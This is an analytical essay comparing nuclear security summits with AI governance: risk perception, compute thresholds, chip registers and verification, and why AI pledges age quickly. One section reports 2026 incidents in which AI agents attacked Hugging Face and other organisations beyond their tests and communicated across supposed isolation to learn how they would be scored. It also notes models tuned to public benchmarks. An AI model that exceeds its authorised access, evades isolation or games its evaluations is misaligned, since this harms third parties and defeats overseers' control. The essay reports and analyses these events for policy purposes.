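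Bunn and Harrell acknowledge that their sample under-represents developing countries, and that countries that had made progress were probably more willing to take part. Their study still seems to be the best evidence on why governments act, and it suggests that the September 11 attacks prompted more action than the memory of Hiroshima did.

Governments with such different estimates could make similar pledges, probably in large part because the pledges required them to give up little. A government with no further use for its HEU can give it up whether it puts the chance of a terrorist bomb at one in a million or one in three. It may even save money on guards, though only five of the countries in the survey had rules that gave sites a strong financial incentive to get rid of material. Tobey proposed another way around the disagreement for the Seoul summit. Leaders could promise to protect their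 material against every threat that their own intelligence services found plausible, without having to agree on what the threats were.

Agreement on how likely the danger is matters more when the remedy requires governments to give up something valuable, because they will want to know the odds. Doubts about probability did little harm at the nuclear summits but could seriously hinder talks about slowing down AI.

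### Which AI harms?

At the AI summits, governments consider several possible harms and disagree about how severe and how likely some of them are. The nearest thing to a common reference is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of the expert assessment launched at the Bletchley summit. More than a hundred experts contributed, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the work. They treat some harms as established, though often without good figures on their extent. Criminals use AI to commit fraud and to make sexual images of people without their consent, and both criminals and state-linked hackers use it in cyber attacks. The experts left open whether AI will ultimately help attackers more than defenders.

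Help with biological weapons is the AI harm that most resembles nuclear terrorism. The feared attacker is a third party, and nobody doubts that an engineered epidemic could be terrible. The disagreement is over how much an AI system would add to what a malicious person could already do. The experts noted that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. This doesn't show that such help is likely, but governments could probably agree on this danger as easily as they did on the danger of stolen uranium.

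Loss of control is harder to agree on. It means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. At worst this would be at least as bad as a nuclear attack, but experts disagree widely on how likely it is, and some think the idea is confused. The 2026 assessment was that existing systems couldn't cause it but were improving at some of the relevant skills. Unlike the danger from terrorists, this one would come from the developers' own products, so a government that takes it seriously has to scrutinize companies it may be proud of.

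The experts could not settle the size of AI's effect on jobs. They saw little sign of a change in overall employment by early 2026, but some signs of weaker demand for young workers in occupations exposed to AI. Ministers can also see the same change as both a loss for workers and a gain in productivity, whereas no minister sees an upside in a terrorist nuclear bomb.

Concentration of power divides governments most directly, because one government may want what another fears. A country without large AI companies may worry about depending on a few American or Chinese ones. At the Paris summit, the American vice president, JD Vance, warned against relying on cheap AI from authoritarian states, which he said meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", according to the German broadcaster DW. He was worried about concentrated power in the wrong hands, and would not have wanted a remedy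 that distributed American firms' power more widely.

### Two refusals in Paris

Whether a government signed the Paris AI summit statement of February 2025 reveals little about how dangerous it considers AI. The Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, reported that sixty governments signed, including China's, along with the European Union and the African Union. The United Kingdom and the United States refused, apparently for opposite reasons.

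The British government said it agreed with much of the statement, but that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not adequately address "harder questions" about national security. The minister Twycross (2025) gave the same explanation five months later in a letter to another peer, and added that Britain had signed agreements on sustainability and cyber security at the same summit. Downing Street also said the statement did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). By its own account, Britain did not sign because the statement was too weak on some dangers.

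Not everyone accepted the British government's reasons for refusing to sign. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, found it hard to tell exactly what the government disagreed with. His point is fair, because Britain could have signed and asked for more on security, as countries that wanted more on disarmament did at the nuclear summits.

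The Americans gave no formal reasons for not signing. Vance's speech is the best guide to their thinking, and in it he warned against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime", as the Law Gazette reported. President Emmanuel Macron, the summit's host, also wanted to cut red tape but thought that trustworthy AI required some regulation, according to DW. So one government wanted more said about security, another feared regulation, and sixty could sign because the statement required little of them.

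In New Delhi a year later, security was one of seven themes. A government with few chips and no AI companies may see missing out on the technology as the more immediate danger, so the wider agenda does not necessarily show a loss of seriousness. The nuclear summits met a similar concern. Tobey wrote that the Non-Aligned Movement and others suspected nuclear security of being a pretext for denying them useful technology. The nuclear organisers could partly address this by helping countries switch their reactors to low-enriched uranium, which kept the reactors running. The organisers of AI summits have mostly responded by adding themes.

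### Did 2026 narrow the gap?

If incidents change governments' minds more than arguments do, an attack in July 2026 should have affected how they saw the danger of frontier AI. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents were the likely attackers, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

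METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly looking for information on how the test would score them.

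At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by early September, according to Reuters. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites over the summer.

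These incidents are evidence about loss of control, but people can read them in different ways. Hundreds of agents co-operated on something their developer, OpenAI, had not asked for, and OpenAI took a week to find out. But engineers had set the agents to work on hacking, in tests with faulty barriers, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew. The experts who had judged that existing systems couldn't cause a loss of control could reasonably keep that view while taking the possibility more seriously.

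Laboratory leaders reacted more strongly than most governments. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Three days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposing outside evaluators inside the companies, an industry agreement on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although his company had delayed a model over safety concerns.

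In 2026 the heads of American AI companies were trying to persuade President Donald Trump that the danger was real, but he was unmoved. By 14 September he had declared that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported, and at the end of the month he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. At the nuclear summits, by contrast, an American president spent six years persuading other governments of a danger. Officials have reason to be cautious about the company heads, who have an interest in rules that suit them, though it is unusual for an industry to publicize its own accidents.

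Trump did not deny every danger. In September, two months after Brookings published *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), his government agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents. He also signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls. These steps fit a government that accepts accidents can happen but doesn't think them likely or serious enough to justify slowing down. Elsewhere the worry seems to have grown. *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a warning from António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, that AI was advancing faster than governments could measure or regulate it. That was on 6 July, before the Hugging Face attack. Swiss members of parliament brought their motions for minimum standards on extreme risks that autumn.

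The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people and showed, as Bunn and Harrell describe, that a large group would prepare in secret for a long time and die to cause mass destruction. The intrusions of 2026 did nothing comparable, so they are unlikely to move governments as far. But governments were slow to respond to the 2001 attacks too. The G8 set up a partnership to fund the protection of dangerous materials in 2002, Resolution 1540 followed in 2004, and the first Nuclear Security Summit took place more than eight years after the attacks. Five months after the Hugging Face intrusion, it is too early to say that governments have ignored the warning.

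Attention can also fade after governments agree. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025), an American organisation that rates countries' nuclear security, warned that ideological groups were showing renewed interest in weapons of mass destruction while progress on guarding against insiders at nuclear sites had stalled.

Talks on autonomous weapons suggest that a shared sense of danger would not be enough anyway. These weapons select and attack targets without human control. They are a separate subject from frontier AI, but governments argue about them in similar terms. On 21 November 2026, after a week of UN-backed talks in Geneva, countries agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord, without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico,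 had proposed starting negotiations on a rule book. Campaigners said that most states supported work towards a treaty, and blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The danger was fairly concrete by then, since activists say that armed drones that can strike on their own are already in use. Russia and the United States were among the leading developers of such weapons, and had more to lose from a ban than Chile had from giving up its old reactor fuel.

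## Can frontier AI be counted as fissile material can?

Governments could count some parts of frontier AI, though none as well as they can count uranium. The chips that train AI models are physical objects, so a register of them could work somewhat like a country's nuclear accounts. A developer can calculate how much compute went into a model, but no particular amount corresponds to a particular harm. Model weights are the hardest to count because they are files, and nobody can be sure how many copies of a file exist.

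The nuclear summits rarely needed very precise counts, because checking that a known stock is gone is easier than checking a national total.

### What an inspector can measure

Uranium and plutonium have mass, come from large plants, and give off radiation that identifies them. The IAEA's safeguards glossary describes how inspectors use these properties. They weigh a container, or calculate the mass of its contents from volume and density, and then work out how much of that is uranium-235 or plutonium. To do this, they can send a small sample to a laboratory or measure the radiation without opening the container.

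Each isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so inspectors can use a detector beside a container to measure how enriched the uranium inside is. Plutonium also emits neutrons, several at once when an atom splits by itself, and inspectors can work out how much plutonium there is from the rate at which neutrons arrive together. Uranium emits far fewer, so they use an instrument that fires neutrons into it and counts those that come out. Someone who replaced the uranium with lead could match the weight but not the radiation.

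Dividing these measurements by the significant quantity, which allows for losses in manufacture, gives a number of possible bombs. The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, assuming it had the necessary plants and had already tested the process.

| Starting material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
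| HEU metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium or HEU compounds, such as oxides | As for the metals | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or HEU in used reactor fuel | As for the metals | 1–3 months |
| LEU | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

LEU is on the list because a state with an enrichment plant could enrich it further. The amounts and times together help inspectors decide how much to check and how often.

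Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that the significant quantity is not the least that a bomb needs, though people often take it to be. The US Department of Energy, he notes, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. By the US figure, the 331 kilograms that left Tokai were enough for more than eighty bombs rather than forty. Inspectors have to come often enough that nobody can remove a significant quantity between visits, so adopting 4 kilograms would mean about twice as many inspections. Moore adds that the IAEA is chronically short of money, which makes any change politically charged.

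The unit depends partly on budgets and politics, but the physics of a chain reaction limits the disagreement. Experts can argue about whether it should be 4 or 8 kilograms of plutonium, but nobody could make a case for 8 grams or 8 tonnes.

### What the nuclear accounts miss

Inspectors can count fuel assemblies, but at a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder they have to measure flows, and every measurement has some error. The accountants add the year's receipts to the opening stock, then subtract the shipments and the closing stock. The result is called "material unaccounted for". A nonzero result is normal, because of measurement error and because material sticks to pipes.

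If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the error could be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. A state that removed a little every week could hide the loss within the error, and the IAEA lists this among the known methods of concealment. The summits mostly avoided the problem because research reactors use solid pieces of fuel that can be counted.

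Accurate accounts are also of limited use if a country has a second, secret set of facilities. Inspectors learned this in Iraq, as Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. After the 1991 Gulf War, they found that Iraq had come close to making a bomb, partly in buildings next to the ones they had been inspecting. The IAEA then gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites, but it still relies heavily on tips from intelligence agencies. By Baker's count, it has investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear facilities in four countries, and these tips were the main source in three of them. In the fourth, Iraq, inspectors had special powers from the Security Council.

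Military stocks are mostly outside IAEA safeguards. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusions that year for China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States covered only "selected facilities". The IAEA's rules also allow other states to withdraw material from inspection for some military uses, such as submarine reactors. Reporting of civilian stocks is incomplete too. Hiroshima for Peace found that, of the countries it surveyed, only France, Germany and Britain voluntarily reported their civilian highly enriched uranium to the IAEA in 2022.

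Nobody outside the nuclear-armed governments can check how much weapons-usable material exists in the world. The summits relied on small, known stocks in civilian hands, which were enough for the pledges the organizers wanted. The usual contrast between countable uranium and uncountable AI is therefore too strong.

### Training compute

Training compute looks like a natural unit for AI because it is a single number that developers can work out fairly easily. A common approximation for a language model is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

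Governments have used such numbers as thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, about thirty times as much as GPT-3's. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. California and New York chose the same threshold for their frontier AI laws.

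Compute thresholds for AI models differ by a factor of ten because no physical fact determines where the line should be. Plutonium below a certain mass cannot sustain a chain reaction, but nobody has identified a harm that a model can cause at 10^26 FLOP and not at 10^25. Two developers can also use the same compute and get models of very different ability, depending on their data and methods. The EU's rules therefore let a developer argue that its model is less dangerous than its compute implies, and let the European Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

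The danger also depends on what the model is for. Biden's order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, presumably because a specialised model might help someone make a pathogen with far less compute. The nuclear equivalent would be a kind of uranium that needed a thousandth of the usual weight for a bomb. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists small models with dangerous abilities among the main limits of any policy based on compute.

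Training compute is harder to verify than enrichment because it describes what happened in the past. An inspector can measure the enrichment of a piece of uranium without knowing where it came from, but can't tell how long a model's training lasted by counting its weights. For that, the inspector needs the developer's records or independent evidence of what the chips were doing. The total also depends on what the developer includes. California's law counts later rounds of training as well as the original run. Without such a rule, a developer could stay under the threshold by splitting the work.

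Sastry and colleagues write that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. That seems right for the capacity of a set of chips but too optimistic for the computing done in a past training run. Elsewhere they acknowledge that, with current techniques, monitoring what chips are computing would probably be too intrusive for countries to accept from each other.

Compute thresholds are still useful. Regulators can use them to decide which few developers to look at, and a developer can know before training starts whether the rules will apply. But the thresholds cannot do for AI what the significant quantity does for plutonium. *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* (Kamel, 2024) objects that a significant quantity of compute "will always be a moving target" because algorithms keep improving. Even if algorithms stopped improving, there would be no agreed amount of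 compute that made one dangerous model.

### Copies of a model

Model weights are closer than compute to what people fear. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights is a one-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it may take a few hours and leaves the original in place.

Because AI models can be copied, a promise to give one up is almost impossible to check. When Argentina diluted its highly enriched uranium, that uranium was gone. If a company deleted a model in front of inspectors, they would know only that one copy was gone. Another could be in a backup, on an employee's laptop or with a thief.

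Inspectors could give each file a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, and search for matching files. But this would find only exact copies, because changing a few weights slightly produces a different fingerprint and a model that works just as well. Inspectors would also need access to every computer that might hold a copy, so they could never establish that no copies remained.

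The problem is worse when a developer publishes a model's weights. Sastry and colleagues think this has no obvious nuclear parallel. Information about bomb design has spread, but a government can't build a bomb from that information alone. Published weights let someone with moderate expertise skip training, the most expensive step, so publishing them is closer to giving away enriched uranium than a bomb design.

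In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study of earlier technologies, Vermeer (2024) compares AI with encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. The United States long restricted exports of strong encryption products. The restrictions very likely slowed their spread, but determined users still got them, and there is some evidence that American software companies lost business to foreign rivals. Some products included a deliberately weak version for export, and the resulting security flaws were still turning up decades later. This suggests that controls on something people can copy may slow its spread, but also harm those who obey them.

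The comparison with encryption probably makes AI look slightly harder to control than it is. Encryption runs on any ordinary computer, whereas the largest AI models need specialised chips to run as well as to train, and serving millions of users takes many of them. Vermeer concludes that the nuclear model of governance will be of limited use for AI without a physical asset to control, and chips are the obvious candidate.

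### Chips as the nearest equivalent

Researchers had proposed treating chips like fissile material well before the Geneva summit. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Several focus on the supply of advanced chips, as non-proliferation policy focuses on uranium and plutonium. Critics reply that AI is digital and hard to detect, which is a good objection to counting models but a weaker one to counting the machines that train them.

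Sastry and colleagues make the most detailed comparison. Just as miners extract uranium ore and enrichment plants turn it into LEU or HEU, factories turn raw materials into chips and developers use the chips to train less or more capable models. Both processes are slow and expensive, and outsiders may be able to monitor them. A large data centre also uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide.

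Chips may be easier to control than nuclear goods in one respect, because their production is more concentrated. Each sensitive good listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. A government that wanted to count chips at their source would need to visit only a few factories.

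But Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like uranium itself. Chips process data to produce a model, so a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant. This affects what counting chips can show, because counting centrifuges shows how quickly a country could make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb (its "breakout time"), but not how much it already has.

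The same calculation is possible for chips. A good AI chip of 2023 could do about 10^15 operations a second, or roughly 10^22 in a year at a third of its peak speed. Ten thousand such chips would reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about a year, and a hundred thousand would reach it in about five weeks. The count has to include the speed of each chip, just as a weight of uranium means little without its enrichment. Even a perfect count would give no information about models that the chips had already trained.

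### How a chip register might work

Baker worked out how inspectors could check a count of advanced AI chips. In the imagined agreement, every chip has a unique identifier, states report where each one is, and the chips stay in known factories, warehouses and data centres. The details are meant to show that a reliable system is possible, and Baker does not recommend adopting this particular one. Baker did the study as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, mostly before governments had held any AI summit.

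Most of the methods come from nuclear inspections. Instruments on a chip factory's machines would record its output, and inspectors at the gates would look for undeclared shipments. They would also track purchases of manufacturing equipment, in case a state built a secret factory. Cameras would follow chips in transit. At data centres, inspectors would pick identifiers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. Baker counts at least five layers of defence against anyone hoarding chips at a secret site, and three against tampering with chips at known sites.

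Random checks work well because a serious violation would involve a lot of chips. If a state has declared *N* chips and *M* of them are missing, the number that inspectors must check to have a probability *p* of finding at least one gap is

log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *M*/*N*).

Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them. A check of one randomly chosen chip has a 99 percent chance of missing the violation, but 230 such checks, which inspectors could do in a few days, have about a 90 percent chance of catching it. In Baker's most extreme case, with 2.5 billion chips in the world, inspectors would need about 580,000 checks a year for the same chance.

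To use this formula, Baker assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. This is the closest either study comes to a significant quantity for chips. But Baker bases it on the size of training runs, citing Google's PaLM model of 2022, which used about 6,000 chips for two months. It is an estimate of what a developer would need for a large model, not of what the model could do.

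The formula also works only for chips on the register. Inspectors cannot draw identifiers from a batch that a factory never declared. Iraq's secret nuclear programme escaped inspectors in the same way, and the remedy in both cases is to watch production and look for hidden sites. Inspectors can detect uranium enrichment by collecting and analysing the distinctive particles it scatters, but Baker finds no obvious equivalent for AI. Sastry and colleagues add that chips emit no radiation, so they are harder than nuclear material to detect at a port or border. Satellites may reveal a large data centre by its heat and power supply, but not a warehouse full of chips.

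Baker's cost estimates are encouraging but very rough. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, while in 2023 the world had perhaps 100 to 1,000 large data centres, not all of them with advanced AI chips. Even if AI chips produced everything in the economy, which is an exaggeration, interruptions to data centres would cost about 0.006 percent of world output, compared with 0.002 percent for nuclear inspections. The cost could be much higher if inspectors also had to stop production at chip factories.

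The larger difficulty is that a chip's location does not show what the chip is doing. A container of LEU in a warehouse can't become HEU by itself, so an inspector mostly needs to confirm that it is still there. A chip in its declared place could be forecasting the weather or training a model that an agreement forbids. Baker suggests building chips that keep a tamper-evident log of their activity, but acknowledges that protecting commercial and military secrets would need further research. Nuclear arms control offers no precedent for inspecting software. Baker is optimistic only about training that needs thousands of specialised chips, and only if ordinary consumer chips don't offer a way around the rules.

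### Smuggled chips and location checks

American export controls have given governments some practical experience with tracking chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

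The lower figure is the same as Baker's minimum for a serious violation, and the median is fourteen times as high. Smuggled chips probably end up with many buyers, so no single buyer necessarily has enough to train a frontier model. Nuclear accountants worry about errors of a percent or so, while the researchers could not estimate the number of smuggled chips to within a factor of ten. But no government had tried to register every chip, so the smuggling shows how poorly export controls track chips, not how well a register would track them.

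Estimates of the total number of chips are better, but they can't show where the chips went after the first buyer. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, bases its estimate on chip designers' revenue and what is known about prices. Because so few companies design these chips, this gives a reasonable idea of how much computing power the industry has sold.

Location checks might fill part of that gap. A computer at a known place sends a coded message to a chip, which signs the reply with a secret key, and the computer measures how long the round trip takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond must be less than about 100 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. The method fails if someone extracts the key from the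 chip. It also can't locate an offline chip, though a chip that stops answering would give inspectors a reason to visit.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to build in a way to verify a chip's location. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, opposed compulsory "back doors" and remote off-switches that year, arguing that hackers could exploit them. In December Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed location software that customers could choose to install. This software can help an honest owner trace stolen chips, but a smuggler would not install it.

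In 2025, Baker and four co-authors returned to the verification of AI agreements and described six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. They thought these could eventually be enough together, but much of the technology did not exist yet or had not faced serious attempts to defeat it. The nuclear summits did not have to wait for such inventions, because inspectors had been weighing uranium and measuring its radiation for decades.

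Most chips already in use have no special security features, which is a problem for any such system. This is easier to deal with than the nuclear equivalent because chips become obsolete within years. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so somebody has to guard it or dispose of it. Baker suggests that inspectors needn't watch a country destroy its old chips, because the country could keep them in storage until they were no longer worth stealing.

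## Does an AI pledge keep its meaning from one summit to the next?

A pledge to remove plutonium means the same thing two years later, because the plutonium has barely changed. An AI pledge that names an amount of compute or a level of ability goes out of date much faster. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given ability, and other companies publish models with the same ability within months. Pledges about procedures, such as testing every new model before release, keep their meaning longer, but a company can fulfill one and still carry out the procedure badly.

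Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so about 0.006 percent of it decays in the two years between nuclear summits. A government that promised to remove 10 kilograms in 2014 would have had about half a gram less to remove in 2016. Civilian plutonium also contains some plutonium-241, which has a half-life of about 14 years, but even a stock that was one-tenth plutonium-241 would lose only about 1 percent in two years. Uranium-235, with a half-life of about 700 million years, hardly decays at all.

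A promise to report every training run above 10^26 FLOP will require the same thing in 2028 as in 2026, because a FLOP is as fixed a unit as a kilogram. But the ability a developer gets from that compute changes, so the threshold won't keep marking the same level of danger, whereas a pledge about an amount of uranium will.

### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Suppose governments set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP because models trained with that much compute could do something dangerous. If algorithmic efficiency improves *r*-fold each year, a developer could reach the same ability *t* years later with 10^26 / *r*^*t* FLOP. That amount depends heavily on *r*, and researchers disagree about the value of *r*.

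Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of ability. They assumed that a model's ability *C* depends on its training compute *F* like this:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much a developer gains from extra compute, and *b* measures the quality of the developer's methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed to reach the same ability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). The researchers estimated *k* at about 0.17 by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained the same way. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by about 0.3 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of about 6 each year.

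Small errors in *k* change this result a lot. Meta's Llama 2 models gave a factor of 4 and its Llama 3.1 models gave 20, within a full range of 1 (no improvement) to 50. Using the models with the best methods, rather than the most capable ones, the researchers got about 9, with a range of 3 to 40. They also lacked the data to test whether the rate is the same for small and large training runs.

Other estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found roughly a threefold improvement a year by tracking the price of using open models and adjusting for cheaper hardware. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* found 1.6-fold with training data and model size held fixed. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* based its much higher figure on the least compute any developer had needed to reach each level of ability.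 In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviewed the published estimates and found a range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Ho's best guess was tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

The table applies five of these rates to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

| Improvement per year | Source of the rate | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
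| 1.6-fold | *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | *The Price of Progress* | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 60-fold | MIRI Technical Governance Team | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The estimates differ partly because the lowest counts only better algorithms, while the highest counts every way of catching up with an ability that someone else has already reached. Catching up takes less compute because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's ability with 3 percent of its training compute. Ho also suspects that most of the measured gains come from better data rather than better algorithms.

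The catch-up rate matters more for a summit pledge, because governments would worry about anyone who reached a dangerous ability, whatever method they used. That is a reason to plan for a rate closer to tenfold than threefold. The 60-fold figure is less reliable because it comes from a weighted average with subjectively chosen weights, and because developers can train models to do well on the tests behind such figures.

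Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that the Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index of general ability, while GPT-4 scored 126. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP, like the EU's, would therefore cover GPT-4 but not the later, more capable Kimi K2.5.

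A fixed threshold also covers more models as budgets grow. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though some of that goes to running models rather than training them. Even the largest developers' ordinary models will probably exceed a threshold that once only frontier models reached.

### Measuring ability instead

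Governments could avoid this by writing a pledge about what a model can do. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. Researchers give a model software tasks, record how long each task takes a human expert, and estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a figure of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released about two weeks after the Paris summit, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later.

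Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 eleven days before the New Delhi summit opened. METR estimated that it could handle tasks about 12 hours long, with a range from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The length of task that the best models could handle therefore grew at least fivefold between the Paris and New Delhi summits, and perhaps twelvefold or more.

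METR's January figures imply that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days since 2024. Over two years, time horizons would grow nearly fiftyfold at the first rate and about three hundredfold at the second. A pledge to take special care with any model that can do an hour's work would have covered only frontier models in early 2025. Two years later, it would cover almost every model on sale.

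The measure also changes. In January METR replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228, and GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 although the model was the same. If governments had promised extra checks on models with a time horizon above three hours, GPT-5 would have been exempt under the old tasks and covered under the new ones. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Nuclear inspectors can also disagree about how much material weighs, but using different scales doesn't change the measured weight by half.

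METR updated its measurements again in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. But no model met METR's standard on work that depends on judgment.

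Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such figures badly overstate progress in ordinary work. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of task that models completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. Epoch AI also tested six models on its own staff's work that autumn, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

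These are good objections to using time horizons to predict how AI will affect jobs. They matter less for pledges about hacking, because an attack on a computer system, much like one of METR's tasks, either works or fails. So the abilities that governments most want to limit may be among those that improve at the faster rate.

### When other developers catch up

A pledge by the leading companies also loses force as other developers publish models of similar ability. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model on each day from January to late May 2026 with earlier closed models and found that the open-weight models were four months behind on average. The gap was six months if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. From 2023 to October 2025, the average had been about three months.

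The true gap is probably longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best models. In hacking, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

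The Paris and New Delhi summits were twelve months apart, and Geneva will follow New Delhi by sixteen. On any of these estimates, an ability that companies promised at one summit to guard would be available for download well before the next. Many people could also run it, since Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

A change in what a pledge means can have practical consequences. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, and each attack cost about $1,000.

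AISI's researchers describe the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. A short-lived pledge can therefore still be worth making. Companies could promise defenders early access for a fixed number of months, and that would help them prepare even though the ability eventually spread.

### Pledges that would last longer

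The simplest way to make a pledge last is to commit to a procedure. A promise to test every new model before release, or to report serious incidents within a week, applies to next year's models as well as this year's. Velasco and colleagues cite the Seoul summit, where companies promised to present their risk management plans at the Paris summit nine months later. That pledge had a date and a product that anyone could check, as the best nuclear pledges did.

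But checking that a company has published a plan doesn't show that the plan is any good, and the company can rewrite it later. Tests also go out of date. By January 2026 METR had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, and when a model passes every task in a test, the test can't show how much further its abilities go. Governments could ask companies to include in their tests some tasks that each new model fails, which would keep the pledge meaningful without naming a level of ability.

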